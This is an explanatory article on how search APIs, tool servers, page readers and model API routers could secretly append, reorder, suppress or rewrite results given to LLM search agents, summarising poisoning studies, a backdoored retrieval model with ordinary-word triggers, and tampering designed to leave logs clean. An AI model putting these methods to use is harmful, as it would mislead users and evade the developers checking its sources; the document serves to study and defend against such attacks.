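# How search and tool intermediaries can manipulate the results they give to LLM agents

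## How a search agent gets its evidence, and who handles it on the way

A large language model's (LLM's) knowledge of the world comes from its training, so it needs outside text in its input to answer questions about anything recent or obscure. A search agent is an LLM system that finds this text itself. It writes its own search queries, reads the results, and decides whether to search again or answer. ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek all do this when they search the web, as do "deep research" products, which work on a question for many minutes and return a long report with citations.

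The agent usually reaches the web through services that other companies run. An intermediary is any service between the agent and its sources that could read or change what passes through. Most intermediaries presumably pass information on faithfully, but a dishonest operator could add a result, reword a summary or drop a page, and the agent would have little to compare the altered version with.

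### The loop

The cycle starts when the model turns the user's question into a search query. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 171,264 conversations and their search logs, donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The models rarely searched for a question as typed. Nearly 80 percent of prompts had more than 20 terms, while almost all queries had fewer than about 15. One prompt often led to several queries, with averages ranging from 1.80 on Claude to 4.55 on Grok.

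Each query goes to a search API, a service that returns a ranked list of results to a program as data. Each result has a title, an address and a snippet, the short text shown with it. Brave's search API, for example, returns at most 20 results per response, and each can include a main description and up to five further excerpts from the page, according to its documentation, *Service APIs*. Agents often work with fewer results. Amani and colleagues counted about 5 per query on DeepSeek, 9 on Claude and Grok, and 14 on ChatGPT.

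Search tools sometimes write snippets themselves instead of quoting the publisher. The search tool in *InfoAgent* (2025), a research agent, cuts each page into chunks of 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), narrows them in several rounds to the three that best fit the query, and gives those to a small language model, which writes the snippet. The snippet therefore depends on a search engine, two ranking models and the language model that writes it.

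The model may then pick pages from the list to open. A page reader, a service that fetches web pages and returns their text, retrieves them. Here too, the agent may get only part of the page. *InfoAgent*, for example, returns only the best-matching chunk of 2,048 tokens. The agent never opens most results. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, logged every result that reached an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In 6,519 of the 6,869 result records they could assess, the agent saw only the title, address and snippet.

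After reading, the model either answers or writes another query, which depends on what the last one returned. Amani and colleagues found that later queries took more of their new terms from earlier search results. The queries also became more specific, adding dates, places and names. In *Security of Deep Research Agents*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide a research agent's work into retrieval, planning, evidence integration and report writing, and they treat the path from what the agent has read to what it plans next as a separate trust boundary. An ordinary search agent may repeat the cycle of searching and reading a few times, while a deep research agent, by their account, may repeat it tens or hundreds of times.

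A trajectory is the whole sequence of queries, results, page reads and reasoning steps in one task. Users see little of it beyond the answer and its citations. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, Amani and colleagues found that between 14 and 53 percent of claims rested on pages that the search had returned but the answer did not cite, so a reader who checks every citation can still miss the page that a claim came from.

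### One question and the services it passes through

Suppose a parent asks an agent which of two child car seats is safer. The agent's software, a program on the parent's computer or on some company's server, sends the question to a model along with a list of tools the model may use. The model cannot run a search by itself. In OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for programmers, the exchange has five steps:

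1. The software sends the model a request that lists the available tools.
2. The model replies with a tool call, here a search for the crash-test results of the two seats.
3. The software runs the search.
4. The software sends the model a second request, which contains the search results.
5. The model answers, or replies with another tool call.

Many developers connect their software to model providers through a model API router, a service that forwards an agent's requests to one of several providers and returns the replies. Routers spare developers from managing separate accounts and keys, and they are popular. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports over 240 million downloads of LiteLLM, an open-source router, from one software repository, and more than 400 models on offer through OpenRouter, a commercial one.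 If the parent's agent uses a router, the question, the model's tool call and everything afterwards go through it.

In step 3, the agent's software may send the query to a tool server instead of calling the search API itself. A tool server is a program that offers tools, such as search, to agents through a common interface. The code of one community tool server on Glama shows that it sends the query to Brave, parses the reply, joins the description and the extra excerpts into one string, builds a new list of results, and labels each entry with the source "brave". The label is a constant in the server's code, so it would be the same whatever the entry contained.

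A search API gets its results from a search engine, which may belong to a different company. Brave crawls and indexes the web itself, but the tool in *InfoAgent* sends its queries to Google and turns to Brave and Bing when Google returns nothing. In the car seat example, the results could come from any of several engines, and the agent would see them in the same format.

Suppose the model now opens a page from a crash-test laboratory. The page reader fetches it, the software adds the text to the next request, and the router passes that request to the model. The table shows each party's position in this chain and what a party in that position could do, not how any company behaves.

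| Party | What it sees | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Agent software | The whole trajectory | Anything (the user has to trust it) |
| Model API router | The question, the tool calls, every result or page sent to the model, the answer | The query on its way to the search; the results on their way to the model; the answer |
| Model provider | Every request that arrives, and its own replies | The tool calls and the answer |
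| Tool server | The query or the requested address, and what comes back | The query, the list of results, the snippets, the page text |
| Search API | The query and the account that sent it | Which results appear, their order, titles, addresses and snippets |
| Underlying search engine | The query, as the search API forwards it | Which pages are in the index, their ranking, the excerpts |
| Page reader | The requested address and the page | The page text, or whether the page appears to load at all |
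| Publisher of a page | A visit, usually from the page reader | Its own page |

Some agents have a shorter chain because the model provider runs the search. Anthropic's API, according to its documentation, runs the searches and gives Claude the results, several times within one request if needed, so the agent's software never calls a search service. This removes the separate tool server and leaves the choice of search engine to the provider.

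Routers now handle search as well. In OpenRouter's *Web Search*, the model writes a query, OpenRouter runs the search, and the model receives addresses, titles and snippets. By default, OpenRouter uses the model provider's own search if there is one, and otherwise uses Exa, a separate search company. According to LiteLLM's *Web Search Integration*, its gateway can send the model's query to another service such as Tavily, and an agent that asked for Anthropic's own search tool still gets a reply in Anthropic's format. These are advertised features with sensible uses, but with them a developer can know which model wrote an answer without knowing whose search results it used.

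### Why an encrypted connection does not help

All these links normally use Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind the padlock in a web browser. TLS keeps outsiders from reading or altering data between two endpoints, and it lets one endpoint check the identity of the other. Someone who taps the line between the parent's computer and the router gets nothing useful, but the router is itself an endpoint, so TLS doesn't stop it from reading or altering the data.

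Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that the router ends the client's TLS session and opens a new one to the model provider. Between the two sessions, the router holds the prompt, the response and every tool input and output in plain text. This is how a proxy of this type ordinarily works, and it doesn't involve breaking any encryption. Fu and colleagues call it authorized mediation: the router does not need to defeat transport security, as a network eavesdropper would, or persuade the model to misbehave.

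TLS also doesn't let the agent check whether a reply was changed after it left the provider. Some kind of signature from the provider could make this possible, but *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) notes that no provider enforces such a check between client and model. Some of the 428 routers tested for the paper were caught tampering with traffic.

The same reasoning applies to search. When a page reader opens the laboratory's crash-test page, it can use the site's certificate to verify that it has reached the right site. The agent has a separate connection to the page reader, and the certificate for that connection establishes only that the text came from the page reader. A search API's response is even harder to check, because the API composes it and there is no original list for the agent to compare it with. Brave even promotes reordering as a feature, letting customers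 apply their own rules to boost, demote or filter sites.

In step 4 of the loop above, the software sends the search results to the model through the router. So a router that has nothing to do with the search still holds the results in plain text before the model reads them. In the basic pattern that OpenAI describes, each new request contains the conversation so far, so the crash-test page passes through the router again in every later round. OpenAI also has an option in which the provider stores the earlier turns and the software sends only what is new. The page then passes through the router only once, but someone who controls the router can still alter it on that pass.

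Searches run by the model provider are a partial exception, because the provider can encrypt the results before sending them. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, in a copy from September 2025, lists for each result an encrypted field that the software must pass back in later turns. Google Cloud's *Web search*, which covers the same tool on Google's platform, also describes the intermediate results as encrypted. A router on this path cannot read the body of those results, but it does receive each result's title and address unencrypted, along with the passages that the answer cites. It could also still rewrite the answer on its way to the user. The protection applies only if the provider runs the search itself, and LiteLLM's feature changes who runs it.

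### What honest providers return

Detecting tampering requires knowing how much search results vary without it. The best available measurement comes from an experiment by Selvam and Ghosh, who kept the agent fixed and changed only the search API, using Brave, Tavily and Firecrawl in turn. The agent's model, GPT-5.4, had the same instructions each time, with up to ten rounds per question and up to ten results per search, and all page text came through a single page reader. They ran 100 questions with each API, for a total of 300 trajectories. The questions came from SealQA-Hard, a set of 254 for which ordinary search results tend to conflict or be unhelpful. They used a second model, Kimi K2.6, to label whether each result supported the correct answer. One of them checked a sample of the labels by hand and agreed with 94 percent of the clear cases.

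| Per 100 questions, unless stated | Brave | Tavily | Firecrawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 25 | 25 | 26 |
| Results already supported the correct answer before the agent opened a page | 30 | 16 | 16 |
| Support appeared only in a page the agent opened | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| At least one snippet contradicted the correct answer | 27 | 21 | 28 |
| Agent tried to open at least one page | 65 | 76 | 81 |
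| Average searches per question | 2.29 | 2.74 | 2.51 |
| Average attempts to open a page, per question | 1.02 | 1.30 | 1.28 |
| Median search-result text per question, in tokens | 7,810 | 5,911 | 2,704 |

The three services have similar scores in the first row, but the other rows differ more. The scores are low because the questions are meant to be hard, and with only 100 questions the margins of error are wide, so a true gap of several points could be hidden. With Brave, the agent saw usable support for nearly twice as many questions before opening any pages. With Firecrawl, it got about a third as much text and opened pages more often.

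The three versions of the agent also differed in which questions they got right. All three succeeded on 10 questions, exactly two on 12, only one on 22, and none on 56. Choosing the best provider for each question in hindsight would have given 44 correct answers, compared with 26 for the best single provider.

Some of the difference between providers could come from the agent, which writes its own queries and may word them differently for each service. On 74 of the questions, however, its first query was identical with all three services. For those questions, the first response supported the correct answer 20 times for Brave, 10 for Tavily and 7 for Firecrawl. This is fairly strong evidence that the services return different content for the same query, although Brave leads partly because it sends more text.

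The figures for which questions each version solved are less reliable. Selvam and Ghosh report one set of runs per provider, collected one provider after another on a single morning. Repeating the runs with the same provider would probably have changed some results too, and without that repeat nobody can tell how much of the gap between 26 and 44 is noise.

Their overlap counts compare answers rather than web addresses. Amani and colleagues found large differences in which sites the search engines behind the four chat platforms returned. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results on ChatGPT and Grok but were missing on Claude. Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media and shopping site, was prominent on DeepSeek and absent elsewhere. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) used 1,000 ranking questions that a shopper might ask, such as which smartphones are the most reliable, to compare the sites that four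 AI systems cited with those in Google's top ten. The overlap was low for all four, including a Gemini model that uses Google Search itself. Some of that gap must come from how the models select what to cite, since the study compared sites the models cited with sites Google returned.

Disagreement between providers on a single question is roughly what one should expect. If a parent asks two agents the car-seat question and they cite different sources, or even recommend different seats, that difference alone does not show that anyone manipulated the results.

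Attack studies usually measure the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the agent's output meets the attacker's goal. Studies define that goal very differently. Luo and colleagues describe one attack in which an altered page turned up in 57 to 76 percent of research runs and was cited in 38 to 51 percent of reports, so its success rate depends on which outcome is counted. In their own experiment, they used a stricter definition, counting only cases where the attacker's product was the top pick, and found a rate of 16 to 28 percent. They add that success rates from different studies are not comparable unless each study also reports what its attacker knew and could do.

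An ASR also needs to be compared with an honest run, because agents can give wrong answers even without an attack. One of Selvam and Ghosh's questions was how many times Blake Shelton won as a coach on the television show *The Voice* between 2015 and 2023. The correct answer is five. In the Brave run, one snippet listed the five winning seasons, but others repeated his lifetime total of nine, and the agent answered nine after one search without opening a page. It also answered nine with Tavily and Firecrawl. If nine had been an attacker's target answer, all three runs would have counted as successes without any manipulation.

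## What makes an intermediary an attacker, and how it differs from a bad web page

Results from an honest service can also lead to wrong answers, so a definition of an attack has to start from how the results the agent received differ from what an honest service would have sent.

### A definition

Call the agent's query at step t qₜ, and call the list of results that an honest service would return for it Pₜ. The agent receives a list P′ₜ, which may be different:

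P′ₜ = τ(qₜ, Pₜ, q₁, …, qₜ₋₁)

The letter τ (tau) stands for whatever the intermediary does to the response before passing it on. The formula includes the earlier queries because a service that has seen an agent ask about the crash tests of two car seats can tailor its reply to a later question about recalls. For a page reader, the query is a page's address and the list contains only that page.

An honest intermediary leaves the list of results unchanged, or changes it only in ways its customers know about, such as removing duplicates. It becomes an attacker when it secretly changes the results, or secretly uses what it reads, to serve someone else at the user's expense. A bug that cuts off half of every snippet may also do damage, but it isn't an attack because nobody chose it to push the answer in some direction. A controlled result is a search result or page text whose content the attacker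 chose.

For a tool server, a page reader or a router, Pₜ is what it receives from upstream, so anyone who could compare that with what it sends on could tell whether it had altered anything. A search API has no upstream copy, so its Pₜ is the hypothetical list that its ordinary ranking would have produced.

### What an intermediary can do to a response

The table applies seven operations to the car-seat question and sets them beside what someone who only publishes web pages could do.

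| Operation | Example | What is left in the response | What a publisher could do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append | Add a review that favours one seat | The added result, with nothing to mark it as added | Get its own page ranked |
| Replace | Put that review where the crash-test laboratory's page was | The new result, but no sign of the old one | Outrank the laboratory |
| Reorder | Move the laboratory's page from first place to tenth | Nothing, since every result is genuine | Push its own pages up |
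| Suppress | Drop the laboratory's page, or report that it failed to load | Nothing | Take down its own page |
| Rewrite a snippet | Change the score shown under the laboratory's address | False text under a genuine address | Write its own page's description, or edit a page that accepts edits |
| Rewrite a page body | Change the score in the page text | False text under a genuine address | Change its own page, or a page that accepts edits |
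| Observe | Record that this customer is choosing a car seat | Nothing | See visits to its own page |

When an intermediary appends, replaces or rewrites text, the false text is in the response, so anyone who kept a log can check it later by fetching the same address through another route. If the laboratory's own site gives a different score, the copy in the log is suspect, but the difference does not show who changed it. The page may have been updated since, or the site may send different text to different visitors. Luo and colleagues describe how a publisher could recognise the page readers that agents use and show the false version only to them. None of the studies they reviewed had examined this.

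Reordering and suppression are harder to catch because the response contains no false sentence. The only way to notice them is to compare the list with another one, and honest search services already return quite different lists for the same query. A dishonest page reader is especially hard to catch because it can report that a page failed to load, which often happens anyway. When Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) stored ordinary Google results for experiments in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, about 30 percent offered nothing beyond a snippet because of paywalls and blocks on automated visitors.

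The effect of reordering results depends on how many of them the agent reads. Chen and colleagues found that the rank of a planted result made little difference to whether it worked, which makes sense if the model reads all ten results. But if the agent's software keeps only the top five, moving a page from third to eighth keeps the model from seeing it.

Because agents open so few pages, they may never compare a rewritten snippet with the page behind it. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) warns that a model may repeat misleading text from a snippet. The answer would then cite the laboratory's real page, and a reader who opened it would have to notice that the number in the answer is not there.

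An intermediary that only observes returns exactly Pₜ, so inspecting the results cannot detect it. What it learns can still be sensitive. Luo and colleagues' *MosaicLeaks* is a benchmark of 1,001 research tasks that mix private company documents with the public web. A model given only the agent's query log could infer what the company was investigating, and even the answers to some private questions. Observing also helps an intermediary prepare for the other operations. It can pass everything on unchanged for months, then alter one reply when a query of interest arrives, so clean results on a batch of test queries are weak evidence about other queries.

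An intermediary can do all of this without prompt injection, which is text in retrieved content that the model follows as if it were an instruction. A result it controls can contain an injection, but a false crash-test score in an otherwise normal sentence is enough to mislead the agent, and a filter that looks for instructions would miss it.

### How a publisher's position differs

A publisher attacker can only put content on the web and must rely on an honest search service to return it. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025) formalise this in *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines*. A model receives a query Q and the search engine's output S(Q). The attacker publishes content that changes S(Q) to S′(Q), which changes the model's answer. The paper allows the attacker modest means: buying cheap domains, posting on social media, editing Wikipedia (where editors will probably undo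 the change) and search engine optimisation (SEO), which aims to make pages rank higher.

*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) models the same kind of attacker by adding pages to the collection. Each test uses the same query and clean background, plus a fixed number of poisoned pages that the search tool may or may not return.

In both versions, the attacker changes the pages available to the search engine before anyone sends a query. An intermediary acts after the search engine has chosen its results, so it knows the wording of the query, doesn't have to compete for a place in the list, and can target a single customer. It can also present its own text as coming from someone else's address, and it can remove results. A publisher can do very little of this. It can't remove another page from the results except by crowding it out, and it can place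 text under another site's address only if that site accepts contributions.

Anyone can also look at a published page. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) reports that a Reddit community for medical supplements recognised it was a target of content planted to influence AI answers, and changed its moderation. An altered API response goes to one customer and then exists only in that customer's logs, if there are any, so nobody moderates it.

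Publishing a malicious web page is cheap, requires no trusted position, and can reach agents that use any search service, whereas an intermediary can affect only the traffic that passes through it.

### Where published definitions draw the line

The closest published match to τ is the "man-in-the-tool" adversary in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). This adversary controls a transformation, also called τ, of the agent's environment, meaning the search results, database records and other outputs that the agent's tools return. The paper's condition is A(q, τ(e)) ≠ A(q, e), which means that agent A responds differently to query q because τ changed the environment e.

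This condition depends on the agent's response. An altered result that the agent ignores does not satisfy it, although the intermediary has behaved just as badly. An innocent change can easily satisfy it. When Selvam and Ghosh swapped one honest search API for another, 34 of 100 questions got correct answers with some services and wrong answers with others. The formula therefore does not distinguish an attack from a change of supplier, so the definition relies on the word "adversary" to do so. Comparing P′ₜ with Pₜ avoids this problem but requires knowing Pₜ.

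Zhan and colleagues also count SEO and knowledge-base poisoning as ways of becoming a man-in-the-tool, which puts publishers and intermediaries in one category. This affects their ratings of how feasible the attack is. They rate it highest where agents discover third-party tools through the tools' own descriptions, or where a system accepts content from users. They rate it moderate for web-search agents, because of SEO, and lower for closed setups that only call APIs. These are reasonable estimates of how easily an outsider could get in. But if the company behind the search API is the attacker, it doesn't need SEO, and an agent that only calls APIs is fully exposed.

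The definition is too narrow in one respect. It excludes adversaries with access to the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model, but a model API router can normally read that prompt.

Chen and colleagues consider only attackers who publish web pages, and they assume success at the hardest part, which is getting those pages into the search results. Their attacker owns some pages and targets a cluster of queries, made up of the main query for a task and the follow-up queries an agent is likely to send. They assume "placement success", meaning that the search engine returns at least one of the attacker's pages for every query in the cluster and only clean results for any other query. The attacker cannot tamper with the search engine's ranking or index, and does not control trusted sites such as Wikipedia or those of governments and universities.

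The assumption lets them study what a model does with a bad page without first having to get the page ranked. A publisher would therefore have to discount their success rates by the chance of getting placed, but an intermediary would not, because its placement is certain.

Experimenters studying bad web pages can't responsibly plant false pages on the live web, so they build a program that sits between the agent and the search service and edits the results. Chen and colleagues use one that replaces the top result, or the top three, in a list of ten. A real publisher who reached first place would push the honest top result down to second, but this program deletes it, which only an intermediary could do. Zhan and colleagues use a proxy that intercepts the tools' replies and can make one, three or five of ten retrieved passages false. Few publishers could control five of ten, but a search API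 could do so easily. Much of the evidence about bad web pages is therefore literally evidence about bad intermediaries. If anything, it understates the harm intermediaries could do, since the experimenters mostly limit their simulated attacker to what a publisher could do.

### Seven levels, and an attacker who fits two of them

Luo and colleagues sort attackers by capability and count how many of the 34 security studies in their review assume each level. They count some studies at two levels.

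| Level | What the attacker can do | Their examples | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing (there is no attacker) | Invented or mismatched references | 1 |
| C1 | Publish its own pages | Search-optimised pages, content farms | 23 |
| C2 | Edit pages that others run | Forum comments, wiki edits | 3 |
| C3 | Control result slots | Injected results, ads, malicious search tools | 2 |
| C4 | Submit requests to the agent | Users who seek harmful reports | 5 |
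| C5 | Watch queries or traffic | Search providers, network observers | 2 |
| C6 | Control the supply chain | Search APIs, crawlers, tool servers, sub-agents | 0 |

The levels don't consistently run from weakest to strongest, though they are presented that way. A C3 attacker can add text that the model reads, while a C5 attacker, ranked two levels higher, can only watch.

A dishonest search API is harder to classify. The table lists search APIs under C6, as a position that no study has examined, and puts malicious search tools and compromised search proxies under C3, with two studies. Yet an agent usually gets a search tool from a tool server, and tool servers are C6. The paper also places third-party search APIs at the same trust boundary as ad slots and compromised proxies, and says that all of them can insert or replace results. A company that runs a search API and slips an extra entry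 into each response therefore fits both C3, because of what it does, and C6, because of what it controls.

Although the last row shows zero, both C3 studies test one thing a dishonest search API could do, which is add results. *SafeSearch* inserts one unreliable website into real search results. Breadcrumbing appends one entry that the attacker controls to the results of every query, and the agent would read the same text whether the attacker had bought an advertising slot, broken into a proxy or owned the API. Going by how the review codes its studies, none of the 34 gives an attacker control of a service and the ability to suppress, reorder or rewrite results. The review covers only systems that search the web, so it leaves out related work such as the router tests in *Your Agent Is Mine*.

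Stating the attacker's position separately from its permitted operations removes the ambiguity. For example, an append-only intermediary may add a fixed number of results it controls to each response but may not remove or reorder honest ones. This fairly weak attacker could be an advertiser, a hacker with limited access, or a search company that wants to keep its alterations small.

### What the position adds to publishing

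Two sets of experiments allow a rough estimate of how much an attacker gains by not having to rely on a search engine.

Zhang and colleagues studied a strong form of publishing, in which the attacker adds text to a page that agents already read. They put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. In runs without an attack, pages on sites that host user posts, such as Reddit and YouTube, made up 17 to 23 percent of the URLs the agents retrieved. The agents kept retrieving the same few pages when the questions were reworded. The attack, called WARP, adds about 13 words recommending an invented product or business to one of these pages. In one example, it led Co-STORM to recommend a nonexistent Mexican restaurant near Austin.

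WARP is the attack behind the figures of 57 to 76 percent and 38 to 51 percent mentioned earlier. The first is the share of runs in which the altered page reached the agent, and it depends on the agent. The paper's abstract presents the second as a citation rate, as do Luo and colleagues, but in the body of the paper it is the share of reports that named the invented product, counting only the runs in which the altered text had reached the agent. The overall rate is lower, because it is the product of two numbers:

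share of reports that name the product = share of runs that the text reaches × share of those runs that name it

For Co-STORM, this is 60.6 percent times 50.6 percent, or 30.7 percent of all reports. The attack never worked when the search did not return the page.

An intermediary can set the first factor to 100 percent. If the second stayed the same, Co-STORM would name the product in about 51 percent of reports instead of 31. For the three agents, the rate would rise by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7. The gains are not larger because WARP picks its targets well, so a careful publisher can already achieve most of what an intermediary could on these topics.

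An intermediary's advantage over a publisher is much larger on topics where no editable page appears repeatedly in the search results. For questions about muscle-building and weight-loss supplements, the altered page almost never reached the agents, so a publisher using WARP could do almost nothing. An intermediary could still alter whatever the search did return, including a health authority's page. This kind of publisher also depends on the agent using user-content sites such as Reddit, which an intermediary does not. OpenAI's Deep Research cited only three pages from such sites in all 176 reports, while Gemini's cited 623, which suggests that the publisher would have few opportunities to influence OpenAI's product.

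The second factor might not stay the same, however. It varied by topic, from 67–100 percent for alternatives to a roadside assistance club down to 0–30 percent for cryptocurrency investments. Delivering a false claim every time doesn't make it more believable. But WARP's text sat at the end of the snippet, the least favourable place, and an intermediary could put it anywhere.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version with whole Reddit threads instead of snippets, which is the closest these experiments come to rewriting a page body. The added text made up at most 4 percent of the thread, but the agents named the product in 30 to 53 percent of the runs in which they received it.

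Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* makes the comparison more directly by testing the same kind of document both when agents must search for it and when they don't have to. The agents, which ran on the open-weight models gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, worked on 641 questions from BrowseComp, a set of hard problems that take several searches to solve. For each question, the researchers chose a wrong answer and generated a confident document supporting it.

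When the document was inserted directly into the search results, the agents gave exactly the attacker's answer about 80 percent of the time. It made little difference whether the document arrived in the first search or the fifth. Accuracy fell from a little over 20 percent to almost zero, though the larger model's accuracy recovered slightly when the document came late. The agents also searched less and reported more confidence in their answers.

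The researchers then mixed the documents into a collection of more than 100,000 clean ones and left the agents to find them. For the larger model, the success rate was 22.9 percent. Injecting the documents, which guaranteed delivery, had succeeded about 3.5 times as often. If the documents were equally persuasive either way, the search found them in a bit under a third of cases.

That comparison overstates what a publisher could usually do, because the documents were written to fit the exact question, which a publisher would rarely know. A further test used three documents per question, each supporting a single fact taken from the question. This is closer to what someone who knows only the subject could prepare, and the rate was 18.5 percent. An intermediary needs to guess much less. A router receives the user's question and could tailor a reply to it immediately. A search API receives only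 the agent's queries, each of which may reveal only part of a long question, so it has less information than a router but more than a publisher.

Both the 80 percent and the factor of 3.5 probably depend heavily on the setup. BM25, the search method in these tests, matches words and ignores a site's reputation, and 100,000 documents is tiny compared with the web. At least one strong model with web access had already got the questions wrong, and the agents rarely knew the right answer, so they had little basis for doubting a confidently worded document. Other models are much harder to mislead. Chen and colleagues also guaranteed delivery when they tested 13 models on recommendation questions, and the overall attack success rates ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. An intermediary can ensure that an agent receives a claim, but whether the agent accepts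 it depends largely on the model.

### Hard cases

Suppose a search API sells one place in each response to an advertiser. If the entry carries a label that reaches the agent, the API has disclosed the change and is not an attacker. The advertiser is then a publisher who has bought placement. If the API adds the entry without a label, it is attacking as an append-only intermediary. The label may also get lost on the way. The community tool server described earlier rebuilds every result and gives them all the same source name. A server like that could easily drop an "ad" field, and the agent would then read an undisclosed advertisement even though nobody meant to hide it.

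A provider may sincerely believe that official sources, or forums, deserve the top places and rank results accordingly. Pₜ is defined as what the provider's own ordinary rules produce, so these slanted results are Pₜ. The slant can affect answers as much as an attack would, but it is a matter of quality and choice of supplier. It becomes an attack if the provider quietly applies a rule it would not admit to, such as favouring products in which it has a stake. The two cases can look identical from outside, and the definition separates them cleanly only for someone who can see the provider's rules.

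**A hacked proxy.** The operator is honest, but an intruder controls the proxy and manipulates its responses. The attacker is whoever chooses τ, so the operator's reputation and contracts offer no protection. Past good behaviour is also weak evidence of safety, because a break-in can suddenly make a service hostile.

A retrieval model with a hidden trigger fits the definition least well, because no outside service handles the traffic. *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) considers an organisation that downloads a retrieval model and runs it on its own computers over its own trusted documents. The model scores documents against a query and picks the best few. Its supplier has trained it to behave normally until a chosen trigger, which can be an ordinary word such as "author" or "how", appears in the user's question. The system includes the original question with each new query,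 so the trigger is present in every round.

Once triggered, the model can push useful documents out of view, keep one chosen document in view, or select passages that make the agent keep searching. In terms of τ, it reorders and suppresses documents by a rule fixed in advance. Every document is genuine, and the attacker cannot add or rewrite text and never sees the queries. It makes sense to count the model as a hostile intermediary even though the victim operates it, because it stands between the agent and its sources and changes what the agent sees. Testing it with ordinary questions would probably not reveal the attack, because without the trigger, answer quality stayed within about two points of the original.

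**A router that edits tool results.** In this last case, the search API and the tool server are honest, so the agent's software receives the true list. The software sends the list to the model through a router, which changes a score. The software's log contains the true list, Pₜ, but the model reads the altered one, P′ₜ. A developer who checks the log will find accurate results above an answer that contradicts them, and may well conclude that the model made a mistake.

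The router's τ can also use the user's question, the system prompt and every earlier result, whereas the formula gives a search service only the queries. If the software resends the whole conversation each time, the router has to make the same edit in every later round, or the score will change in the model's context. The router can also leave the results alone and alter the query before the software runs the search. The search service then returns genuine results for a query the model didn't write, so a check of the results alone finds nothing wrong.

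## What a single altered response can do

If an intermediary tampers with only one reply, the agent's next search may correct the error. Two experiments tested roughly this case by adding one false page to the results of the agent's first search without altering later results. Both included GPT-5, which nearly always resisted the false page in one experiment if it could search again, but lost most of its accuracy in the other.

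### One false page in the first search

*SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle search results that are unreliable for any reason, including manipulation by the search company. Each test case pairs an ordinary question with a bad outcome, such as recommending a particular antivirus program regardless of its quality. A language model writes a web page meant to cause that outcome. On the agent's first search, the test software fetches the top five Google results, with up to 2,000 tokens of text from each, and adds the false page at the end of the list. Later searches return results without the false page.

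The 300 cases cover five kinds of risk in equal numbers: advertising, bias, harmful advice, prompt injection and misinformation. A judge model uses a checklist for each case to decide whether the bad outcome appears in the answer. On a sample of 200 answers, the judge agreed with one human reviewer 96 percent of the time and with the other 98 percent.

The 17 models all date from 2025. In the simplest agent design, a search workflow, the software searches once for the user's exact question and gives the model the results. With tool calling, the model writes its own queries and may search up to three times. The deep research design splits the question into parts, searches for each, reviews the results, and can repeat this for up to three rounds. The table gives the ASR in percent for the five models that ran in all three designs, and for GPT-5.

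| Model | Search workflow | Tool calling | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.5 | 77.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5 | 70.8 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.1 | 65.8 | 44.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.8 | 64.8 | 30.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 18.9 | 4.9 | 16.1 |
| GPT-5 | 18.4 | 5.0 | – |

The 90.5 percent figure is the highest for any model and design, and the lowest is 4.6 percent, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with tool calling. Without the false page, the agents produced the bad outcome in only 0.81 percent of runs on average, so the page caused nearly all of these failures. Users would have had little reason to suspect anything. When a model rated how helpful each answer seemed, the average with tool calling was 92.2 out of 100 with the false page and 91.4 without it.

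These rates are better for comparing models than for estimating how often a false page would work in general, because Dong and colleagues kept only the 300 of 2,590 candidate cases in which the page fooled a small model, Qwen3-8B. They also report three different success rates for GPT-4.1-mini (77.8, 74.6 and 66.6 percent) in what appears to be the same tool-calling set-up, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

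With real search results, it is hard to know what an agent could have found or what it already knew. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) avoids both problems by using an invented web. GPT-5 wrote four fictional worlds, with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, and Shah and Ozgur removed any question that GPT-5 could usually answer without searching. Several independent articles support each true claim. A search returns ten results with titles, snippets and site names, and the agent can open any number of articles within 100 rounds of tool use.

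In the attack runs, the software put one false article at the top of the first search response. It didn't force the article into later responses, but the article stayed in the search index until the run ended, so a later search could have returned it again. The experiment is therefore a close but imperfect test of what one altered response can do.

With 5,870 runs per model in each condition, accuracy fell from 65.1 to 18.2 percent for GPT-5, from 48.4 to 16.7 for o3, from 39.0 to 8.4 for o1, and from 27.2 to 3.8 for GPT-4o. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the newest model tested. Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, scored close to zero even with honest results, so their scores can't be used to measure the attack's effect.

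One question was about the maximum penalty under an invented law. At least four articles gave the correct figure of $2.5 million. The false article gave $8.7 million, cited a nonexistent review, and dismissed the lower figure as a common error. GPT-4o searched once, read only that article, and answered $8.7 million with 90 percent confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including accurate ones, and still gave the wrong figure.

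The evidence was good enough for people to get these questions right. On a sample of 50, human annotators scored 98 percent with honest results and 93 percent with the false article. This comparison is a little generous to the annotators, because the same person seems to have answered each question under both conditions and may have remembered the answer. The agents, however, had been instructed to be sceptical and to compare sources.

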